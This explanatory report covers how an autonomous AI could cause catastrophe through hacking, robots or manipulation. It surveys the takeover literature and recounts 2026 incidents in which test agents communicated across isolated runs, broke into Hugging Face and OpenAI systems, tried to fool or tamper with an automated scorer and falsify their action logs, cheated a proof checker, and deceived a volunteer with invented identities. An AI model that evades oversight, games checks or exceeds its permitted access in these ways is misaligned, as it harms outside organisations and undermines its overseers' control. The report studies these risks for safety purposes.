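# Three ways an AI acting on its own could cause catastrophe: hacking infrastructure, controlling drones and robots, and manipulating people

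## The three scenarios and where they come from

An autonomous AI catastrophe occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes very large harm through actions that it chose and no person asked for. No such event has happened. Researchers who think one is possible usually describe one or more of three scenarios: the system hacks the computer networks a society depends on, takes control of drones and robots, or manipulates people to gain money, allies and power.

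In the hacking scenario, an AI system becomes very good at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that let someone do things the owner did not permit. It uses them to break into critical infrastructure, meaning the systems for power, water, communications, hospitals and payments whose loss would endanger lives or the economy. It disables many of these systems at once, or disables them again as fast as engineers restore them. Most of the deaths would be indirect, caused by the loss of medical treatment, clean water and food deliveries.

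In the robot scenario, an AI gains control of machines such as military drones, vehicles, and factory or household robots, either because people put it in charge of them or because it hacked them. With enough machines, it could kill people directly or physically stop anyone from switching it off.

In the manipulation scenario, an AI that is better than any human at winning people over uses that skill to gain money, helpers and eventually political or military authority. It doesn't need to hack software or control machines. Strictly speaking, manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than giving them reasons, but many versions of the scenario also include payment and threats.

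The AI acts through computers in the first scenario, moving machines in the second and people in the third, so each scenario faces different obstacles. Good computer security might stop an AI from hacking infrastructure without stopping it from manipulating people. An AI could not use an army of robots in a world with few capable ones, however good its software. The scenarios can also overlap, as when an AI hacks into a drone to control it.

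This report uses three scenarios for convenience, and the division is not an official one. *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists seven techniques an AI could use, adapted from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith: hacking, acquiring money, persuading or coercing individuals, gaining wider social influence, inventing technology, improving itself, and acquiring destructive power, for example by controlling drones. This report does not cover engineered disease or nuclear war, which are also widely discussed routes to catastrophe.

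### Agents, goals and skill

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a robot. UN News (2026) describes agents as systems that can increasingly plan tasks, write software and complete complex assignments with little or no human oversight. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, and it could hardly carry out any of the three scenarios, because each requires a long series of actions in a changing world.

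An agent is misaligned when what it pursues differs from what its developers or users want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from more than a hundred experts, describes two ways this can happen. First, a developer may reward a stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, training may teach the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. None of this implies that a system has experiences or wishes. The report defines terms such as "deception" by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

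Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. A test that instructs an AI system to break into a practice network measures capability. A test of propensity would check whether the system breaks in when doing so is convenient but nobody has suggested it. An autonomous catastrophe requires both, so a high score on a capability test alone is not evidence that a system would hack anyone unprompted.

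"Superhuman" means better than the best human experts at a stated task, but people often use the word for different advantages, including skill, speed and numbers. In checking programs for flaws, a system has superhuman skill if it finds flaws that the best human reviewers miss however long they look. A system that finds only what a competent reviewer would find, but in a minute instead of a day, has an advantage in speed. If a thousand copies of a competent system each check a different program, one per day, they do in a day what would take one reviewer nearly three years, although no copy is better than the reviewer. Speed and numbers may matter as much as skill. They help most when the work divides into independent pieces, and much less with a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

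### From *Superintelligence* to the vignettes of 2023

Fears of losing control over machines go back to the founders of computing; Bengio and colleagues name Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is much of the reason hacking and manipulation feature in the argument today. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the sixth chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would be useful to an AI trying to take over the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and earning money. Hacking would let it steal hardware and money and escape human control. Social manipulation would let it win support and influence what people do. Drones and robots fit the list less directly, through technology research that could create military force.

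Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. He supposes that an AI reaches this level after researchers build a system that helps to improve itself, and it becomes the main source of its own improvement. It then prepares in secret while appearing friendly, and acts openly once nobody can stop it.

In a review that the reading group quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the small increase in brain size that preceded humanity's rise. Davis replied that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might stand to us as an elephant stands to a mouse. The objection considerably weakens the general claim, but it weakens the separate scenarios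 less, because whether better hacking brings power depends on the state of the world's networks, which people can examine without any theory of intelligence.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published four years after Bostrom's book, described similar threats but with humans as the attackers. Researchers from 14 institutions, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the AI company OpenAI, wrote it, drawing on a 2017 workshop. They sorted the threats into digital, physical and political, which correspond closely to computers, moving machines and people. The World Economic Forum's *3 ways AI could threaten our world* gives examples of each: fraudulent messages that AI writes and targets almost unaided, hacked self-driving cars, and bots that spread fake news. The attackers are rogue states, terrorists and criminals, so all of these are cases of misuse, meaning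 harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause.

One of their arguments still applies to the autonomous case. If a single AI system on a central server controls many robots, one attack could make them all fail together. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many systems fail at once because they share a component or supplier. The roboticist Peter Stone told the World Economic Forum that the danger is real but not new. Someone who turned every traffic light in a city green would cause a disaster today, and centralised electricity grids are already prone to large blackouts. He recommended stronger security, backup capacity and decentralised decisions, all of which apply whether the attacker is a person or a program.

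Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, dropped Bostrom's requirement of vastly superior intelligence. By "defeat" he means that AI systems kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument relies on the fact that training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. He supposes that around 2036 a developer trains a system able to do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Dividing the computing power used for training by the amount one copy needs for a year of work gives the number of copies the developer could run for a year with the same resources. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky arrives at several hundred million copies. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then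 earn money to pay for more copies.

Bostrom had already distinguished different ways an intelligence can be "super", in the chapter that *Superintelligence 5* summarises. Karnofsky's argument relies only on the number of AI systems, and it includes all three scenarios. The systems might recruit human allies through deception, threats or genuine promises. They might operate robots and military equipment, many of which their owners would already have put under AI control. They might also infiltrate computers so thoroughly that they could disable most other people's equipment. He compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet, and argues that we should worry about such a population even though it has no bodies here.

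Karnofsky asks his readers to grant that the systems coordinate against humanity "for some weird reason", and leaves the reason to later essays. His argument depends on this premise, because several hundred million copies would not act as one army if they served rival owners or reported on one another. He relies on it again to answer the objection that competing AIs would hold each other in check, arguing that a balance of power does not help if the AIs' goals differ from ours and they are willing to cooperate against us. Some readers expect warning signs, and he replies that civil wars have them too, and that people move quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success. His essay is best read as an argument that AIs could defeat humanity, since it barely addresses whether they would try.

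Steinhardt (2023), in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives*, tried to supply the missing motive. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, imagined a model of about 2030 with superhuman hacking and persuasion, human-level planning, five times human speed and the ability to copy itself. He then wrote four vignettes in which training, competition or human malice leads to disaster:

- A system trained to seek information develops a drive for ever more of it. It goes on to seize computers, disrupt infrastructure, and reach for drones and human allies.
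- Companies under competitive pressure train ruthless business systems, and one of these turns mass-market robots into a military force.
- A government launches a cyberattack with software that copies itself. The software spreads beyond its target and brings down digital infrastructure worldwide.
- Terrorists use a stolen model to engineer a virus.

Steinhardt thought none of the four vignettes was likely on its own, and found the business and cyberattack ones the most plausible. He became somewhat less worried after looking into the details, because hacking and biological weapons proved harder than he had expected. A security researcher he consulted thought a strong enough attack might still infect a large fraction of the world's computers, but that this might no longer be possible for anyone. The vignettes are weak evidence because he wrote them to be plausible. They are more useful as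 a list of things to check, such as how far self-copying software can spread or how many robots people will buy.

### How much harm makes a catastrophe

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a country or the whole world, and catastrophes vary greatly in size. Large economic damage is the mildest. In the Ronin Network theft, which 80,000 Hours cites as the largest cryptocurrency hack up to March 2022, thieves took $624 million and nobody noticed for six days. A loss a thousand times greater would be a national disaster, but the country would very likely recover. Millions of deaths could not be undone, but the survivors could rebuild and would still run their own affairs.

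Permanent loss of human control might kill nobody at first. 80,000 Hours tells a story in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that chase measurable targets, such as fewer recorded complaints, until people have no influence over their lives or their future. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, counts a future under the control of AI, or of a small unelected group, as bad even if everyone is materially well off. Extinction is even worse because it leaves nobody who could recover control.

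Showing that an AI could cause one of these outcomes does not show that it could cause the next. A long blackout could kill a great many people and leave the survivors fully in charge. Karnofsky considers civilisation robust because it came through two world wars without seeming to come close to collapse, so the step from mass death to extinction needs a separate argument. Steinhardt also had a high threshold in mind: extinction, permanent disempowerment, or the permanent loss of key infrastructure.

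### Loss of control, and where experts disagree

Loss of control means, broadly, that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, for instance by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people gradually lose control because they rely on AI for so many important decisions.

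The hacking, robot and manipulation scenarios belong with the active kind, but they do not match it exactly. An AI system that blacked out a country for a month before engineers shut it down would have caused a catastrophe without meeting the definition.

Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for active loss of control. AI systems must have capabilities that could undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI can use to affect the world, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing, unlike a customer service chatbot, can create new computing resources. Their list of relevant capabilities, which does not include robots, includes persuasion, deception, planning, evading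 oversight and self-copying. They also mention offensive skills as a way to keep others from regaining control.

Experts disagree about all three conditions. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will identify dangerous behaviour and prevent it. Better results on hacking tests weaken the claim about capabilities but not the claim about monitoring. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control, and that agents still failed reliably on longer tasks. They also reported that the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such assessments quickly go out of date.

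*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. Agents in cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and they compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The incident is a precursor, meaning a present event or test result that shows one premise of a scenario is partly met.

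The panel, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, went further. In a press statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel's definition of loss of control is looser than the one from February. It requires only that humans be unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, regardless of how hard it would be to regain control. People did stop these agents, so the episode falls short of the February definition. The panel did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control might be.

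Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the framing used by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They argue that talk of misaligned models makes a failure of corporate oversight look like a technical mystery. The panel partly agrees, since it calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson. The two groups disagree about the remedy. Tucker and colleagues want it to centre on established corporate liability, while the panel leaves open whether safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

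## Misuse, accident or the AI's own doing

Harm involving an AI system can come from misuse, accident or autonomous action. In misuse, a person intends the harm. An accident results from a mistake, a badly written instruction or a permission the system should not have had. In autonomous action, the system takes harmful steps as a means to something else, although nobody asked for them and its instructions or its owner's rules do not allow them. The hacking, robot and manipulation scenarios all assume autonomous action. This makes them harder to believe than the same stories about criminals, because people already accept that criminals want money but need an argument for why a program would break into anything when no person wants it to.

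Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, caution against thinking only about machines that take over. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people who lose their water supply because of a program's error have lost some control, even if the program has gained none. An accident could therefore be a catastrophe too, so the case for autonomous catastrophe has to rest on more than the possible size of the damage.

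### Why an agent might seek access or power

Philosophers call the usual argument instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing because it helps achieve another goal, as earning money does for most people.

The argument starts from the fact that people give agents goals, such as fixing a program or passing a test. Critics reply that an instruction does not give an agent the kind of lasting, stable goal the argument depends on. A language model that works on a spreadsheet for an hour may have no aim that outlasts the session, and it may behave differently if someone rewords the request. This objection was good when agents worked for minutes, but it is weaker now that some run for days. An agent that changes direction at every obstacle cannot finish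 a long task, so developers have strong reason to train that tendency away.

Extra access is most useful to an agent when its task is hard and open-ended, and especially when it cannot complete the task by permitted means. Money, computing power, passwords and information can help with almost any goal. So can freedom from interruption, because an agent cannot finish a task after someone has switched it off. This holds even if the agent places no value on its own survival. But these things are not always worth the trouble of getting. An agent asked to translate a letter gains nothing from a second data centre, and if it tried to get one, someone might stop it before the letter was done. Developers also choose which goals to set, and many of those goals have a natural end point or come with a budget.

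Reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, may explain why agents would ignore the rules. If a program checks the result and a cheat passes the check, training strengthens the cheat. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers can look for such cheats and penalise them. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on coding exercises in training also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed this up at the UK's AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The "(Some)" in the title is a reason not to assume that the effect is equally strong everywhere.

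If all this is right, a capable agent may seek access or power without anyone prompting it. The argument doesn't establish how often this would happen, which could be one run in ten or one in a billion. It may also be preventable, because a forbidden route is useful to an agent only if it works, and good monitoring can make sure that it doesn't. Contrived experiments, such as those in which models resorted to blackmail, show that the behaviour is possible. Seeing how it looks in practice requires examining what agents have done to real systems.

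### ChaosGPT and the Kiro outage

In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, a modified version of a program that ran OpenAI's language models in a loop so that they could pursue a goal with tools such as web search. The user gave it goals that included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted menacing messages on Twitter but got no further, which shows that an agent with a terrible goal can be harmless if it lacks the skill to achieve it. The program chose the individual steps, but this was misuse because a person had asked for the harm. The case is therefore not evidence of what an agent does when nobody has asked for harm.

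The outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 is harder to classify. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* repeats a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, fix a problem without human intervention. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. A senior employee told the newspaper there had been at least two such outages, both small and "entirely foreseeable".

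Amazon disputes this account. It attributes the interruption to user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. According to The Decoder, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required, and Amazon made such reviews mandatory afterwards.

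Both explanations can be true. The access controls allowed a drastic step, and the agent chose to take it, whereas an ordinary script deletes only what its author tells it to delete. Still, this looks like an accident, because Kiro was working on its assigned problem with the permissions it had been given, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it got around a restriction. To call an incident autonomous action, one would want evidence that the agent exceeded its permissions, and preferably that its reasoning showed that it recognized this.

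### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 provides that evidence. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of agents at work. The records included the agents' chains of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. When METR writes that agents "believed" or "hoped" something, it is summarising this text.

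OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent in the test gets a piece of software with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents on separate machines, without direct internet access or any approved way to contact one another. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

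The agents rarely gave up, even though the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the program could not be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198.

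The agents could discuss tasks despite their isolation because they could all install software from a shared internal store and had found ways to leave text in it. Agents had already done this during training, when one left a note on 12 May asking others for a missing file. By 26 June agents had gained administrator rights over the store, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI's security team removed a flaw and rebuilt the store, which incidentally erased the messages, and testing resumed. One internal team had noticed the messaging in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how much it mattered.

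On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were writing to each other, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work. One agent with a large budget of computing time issued hundreds of assignments, and others handed over their notes as their runs neared an end.

#### What the agents were after

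In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone after the solutions. METR found instead that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task, and that they turned to Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how their answers would be scored. They had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. From then on, most of their joint work was aimed at deceiving this scorer or tampering with it.

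OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they spent days attacking other computers.

METR used AI to tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The AI tagged 97 for interest in the scorer and 89 for interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. Most agents appeared to have several motives. The AI also tagged 66 for a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, such as passwords and access keys, which is more relevant to the instrumental-goals argument. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable.

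#### The attack and the damage

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next morning the same agent found a flaw that let it read files on the company's servers, and by that afternoon another agent could run commands there. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. About 700 took part in total, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand.

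A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Other agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster (a group of linked computers). A security alert on 19 July then led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, it connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed publicly four days earlier.

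According to OpenAI, the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and acquired credentials to the company's messaging system. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data to a public page. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products. The agents also used four outsiders' accounts on four other services. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reports roughly 17,600 attacker actions during the intrusion, which Hugging Face said lasted five days. The security breach was serious, but nobody was hurt and it was far from a catastrophe.

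#### Doubts, sacrifices and concealment

Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." Another held back from running unauthorised code until a fellow agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and it treated the message as authorisation. Some agents refused, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Even in the middle of a mass break-in, the group rejected a proposal to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering, meaning manipulating people to get access. This shows that training had left some limits in place.

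No agent in METR's records alerted a human, though METR's search found between three and six that considered it. At least a fifth showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% managed in small trials to make the record show one command while the machine ran another. Their reasoning nearly always concerned the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives but less so about the consequences, because a human investigator would read the same records.

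Several agents also tried to help the rest by running experiments likely to ruin their own task or end their run, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to. This fits badly with one part of the instrumental-goals argument, because an agent that treated its own continuation as essential would have declined. But the experiments served a project shared by hundreds of agents, so switching off any one agent would have done little to stop it.

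#### What remains uncertain

METR's inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out both the start of the messaging in training and most of the attack on OpenAI's own network. It did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. There was so much text that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no sign of deliberate deception but were not confident they would have noticed it. OpenAI could redact confidential details. METR acknowledged that wanting to encourage companies to allow such inquiries had affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

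OpenAI's researchers found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the surrounding system, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication also increased, and OpenAI thinks it grew out of exercises in which agents were supposed to cooperate. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

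So most of the instrumental-goals argument came true on a small scale. Agents that could not reach their goal by permitted means, and whose training had rewarded forbidden ones, went looking for access. Their goal remained a good score on a test, and the records METR examined contain no plan to rule anyone. The incident also supports the view that oversight can work. OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitoring switched off for these tests, and it calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. In later trials, adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT product cut the tendency to attack infrastructure, in the best case by a factor of more than 100.

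### Milder cases at Anthropic and in a British test

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But they were online because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built the tests, and they mistook real targets for part of the exercise.

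The three models involved reacted differently to evidence that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised a real company's systems and carried on; in two of its four runs it reasoned that the company must belong to the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It had noted beforehand that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. An internal research model realised that its target had no connection with the exercise and stopped. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment.

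A later search turned up a fourth case, from January 2026. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting, and it then broke into an outsider's system. Anthropic is less worried about this case than about Mythos 5 and its package, because the model tried to quit.

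These incidents are mostly accidents. The systems carried out their assigned test tasks while mistaken about where they were, and a correct description of the environment might have prevented the harm. This excuse is weakest for Opus 4.7, which continued after its understanding of the environment had changed. The excuse also favors Anthropic, which was judging its own models, although it has asked METR to review the evidence.

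A case from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is harder to excuse. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times and deliberately gave the agents internet access. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, AISI had misworded the task so that it seemed impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

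### Did the agents do what they were trained to do?

Some press reports said that OpenAI's models "went rogue". *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used the phrase the day after the first disclosure. It does not appear in OpenAI's two main statements, and several experts reject it. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story carried by Hürriyet Daily News. He points to very lax security and argues that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, calls the break-in an example of negligence.

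In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, treats the same events as a warning. He grants that the damage was minimal, but fears that a future group of agents, equally misaligned and more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. He also does not treat the incident as one company's failure, because milder versions had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

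Cotra (2026) goes further in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, judging the incident more than halfway from the simple test-cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Ajeya Cotra, whose computing estimates Karnofsky had used, was one of METR's investigators. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, but found over a thousand cooperating on projects that outlasted individual runs. She fears that a group of agents could next keep itself running secretly inside an AI company and gradually corrupt the systems meant to detect it. She expects agents to be capable of this within about six months.

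Her "more than halfway" is an impression that can't be checked against any agreed scale. It combines trends in the agents' number, cooperation, persistence and deceptiveness, and assumes that another jump of the same size would lead them to pursue a different kind of project. The agents she studied made little effort to escape human attention. A commenter on her post suggested a simpler description than "rogue agency", namely that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating or hiding information had become useful for that.

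Both this description and Misra's explain the evidence well, but neither removes the cause for concern. According to the instrumental-goals argument, training can produce agents that pursue an assigned goal by forbidden means, even if they never rebel against their training. Misra's sentence is true in that training had evidently encouraged the behaviour, but false in that OpenAI had instructed the agents to use one specified flaw, and many of them noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. This mismatch between instructions and behaviour is misalignment, and negligence explains why it led to a break-in.

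#### Does the difference matter if the harm is the same?

Whether an attack was misuse, an accident or the AI's own doing makes little difference to the victim. Hugging Face had to detect the intruder, shut it out and repair its systems, and would have had to do the same if a criminal gang had been responsible. Legal responsibility need not depend on the distinction either. Tucker and colleagues want the company behind the agents to answer for what they did, and one can agree and still think the agents' behaviour needs a technical explanation.

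Each cause calls for different safeguards. Refusing suspicious requests and prosecuting offenders work against misuse, because there is a person to refuse or prosecute. Amazon's requirement of a second approval is a sensible safeguard against accidents, but it would have done little to stop agents that were already using stolen credentials and treated one another's messages as permission. Preventing an AI from causing harm on its own takes better training, restrictions that hold even if the agent tries to get around them, and monitoring of its actions.

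The distinction also matters for forecasting, because accidents usually stop once someone fixes the cause. But when OpenAI rebuilt its software store and wiped the messages, newly launched agents found another way to communicate within days. They had the same training and the same impossible tasks as the earlier agents, which was enough for the behavior to recur. A scenario in which engineers restore systems and an AI disables them again depends on this kind of persistence, which neither the Kiro outage nor ChaosGPT displayed.

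### How often agents cheat, and how cheating spreads

A single incident is weak evidence of how AI agents tend to behave, particularly when safeguards were off and the tasks were impossible. It doesn't show, for instance, whether the message board led agents to cheat or only attracted those that were already cheating. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* favours caution on this question, since an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

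Cheating can also spread to agents that are not looking for a way to cheat, as a case at Google DeepMind suggests. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs found a weakness in the program that checked them. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents that went there to learn good technique found fraudulent proofs. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Still, only 14% of the agents cheated, even with fraudulent proofs available to copy.

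Counts of misbehaviour differ between models too. In the British exercise, Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs and took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs and took the other two actions, both in the same run. The other five models shared the remaining 44 runs and took none. These figures are a weak basis for ranking the models, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, and AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Even a very low rate would matter at scale. If one run in a thousand went wrong, a developer that launched 50,000 runs would have 50 bad ones.

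Cheating on a task also differs from seeking power. Cheating has served its purpose once the task is scored, whereas an agent seeking power would acquire access its task did not require, keep it afterwards, or prevent people from intervening. A cheating rate measures none of these, since a model might cheat constantly without ever resisting being switched off, or pass nearly every honesty test and still seek forbidden access on the rare occasion when its task depended on it. The Hugging Face records show behaviour closer to power-seeking, because some agents there gathered credentials with no definite use in mind. What they would have done with lasting control of those systems is unknown, since most of them stopped running within a day of getting in.

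## How well AI systems hack

An agent that seeks forbidden access does little harm unless it is good at getting it. "Superhuman hacking" covers several skills that researchers test separately. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, use it to get into a machine, move on to more important machines, and avoid detection throughout. To disable a whole country's computers, it would also have to do this to a great many targets.

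Testers usually switch off the safeguards that block hacking, as OpenAI did before the break-in at Hugging Face. The test scores therefore overstate how well an ordinary customer could use a model to hack, but they are a better guide to what an agent inside an AI company could do.

### Finding vulnerabilities

Specialists have searched the major browsers and operating systems for flaws for decades, so finding new ones is a hard test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes two such trials. Experts gave GPT-6 Astra a goal, the program's source code and ordinary research tools, and let it use up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends.

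Within 29 hours, Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used browser and combined them into a working attack. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. In the operating-system trial, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

OpenAI didn't report any human team's time on the same targets, so the trials don't directly show that Astra is better than the best human hackers. Astra did find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Someone else may have known about them and kept quiet, as criminals and intelligence agencies often do.

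Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges built on real systems, such as a phone or a database, in which the agent gets a fixed objective but no hint about how to reach it. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included finding serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one whose owner has added layers of protection and removed whatever an attacker could use. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's browser result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the two companies chose different targets.

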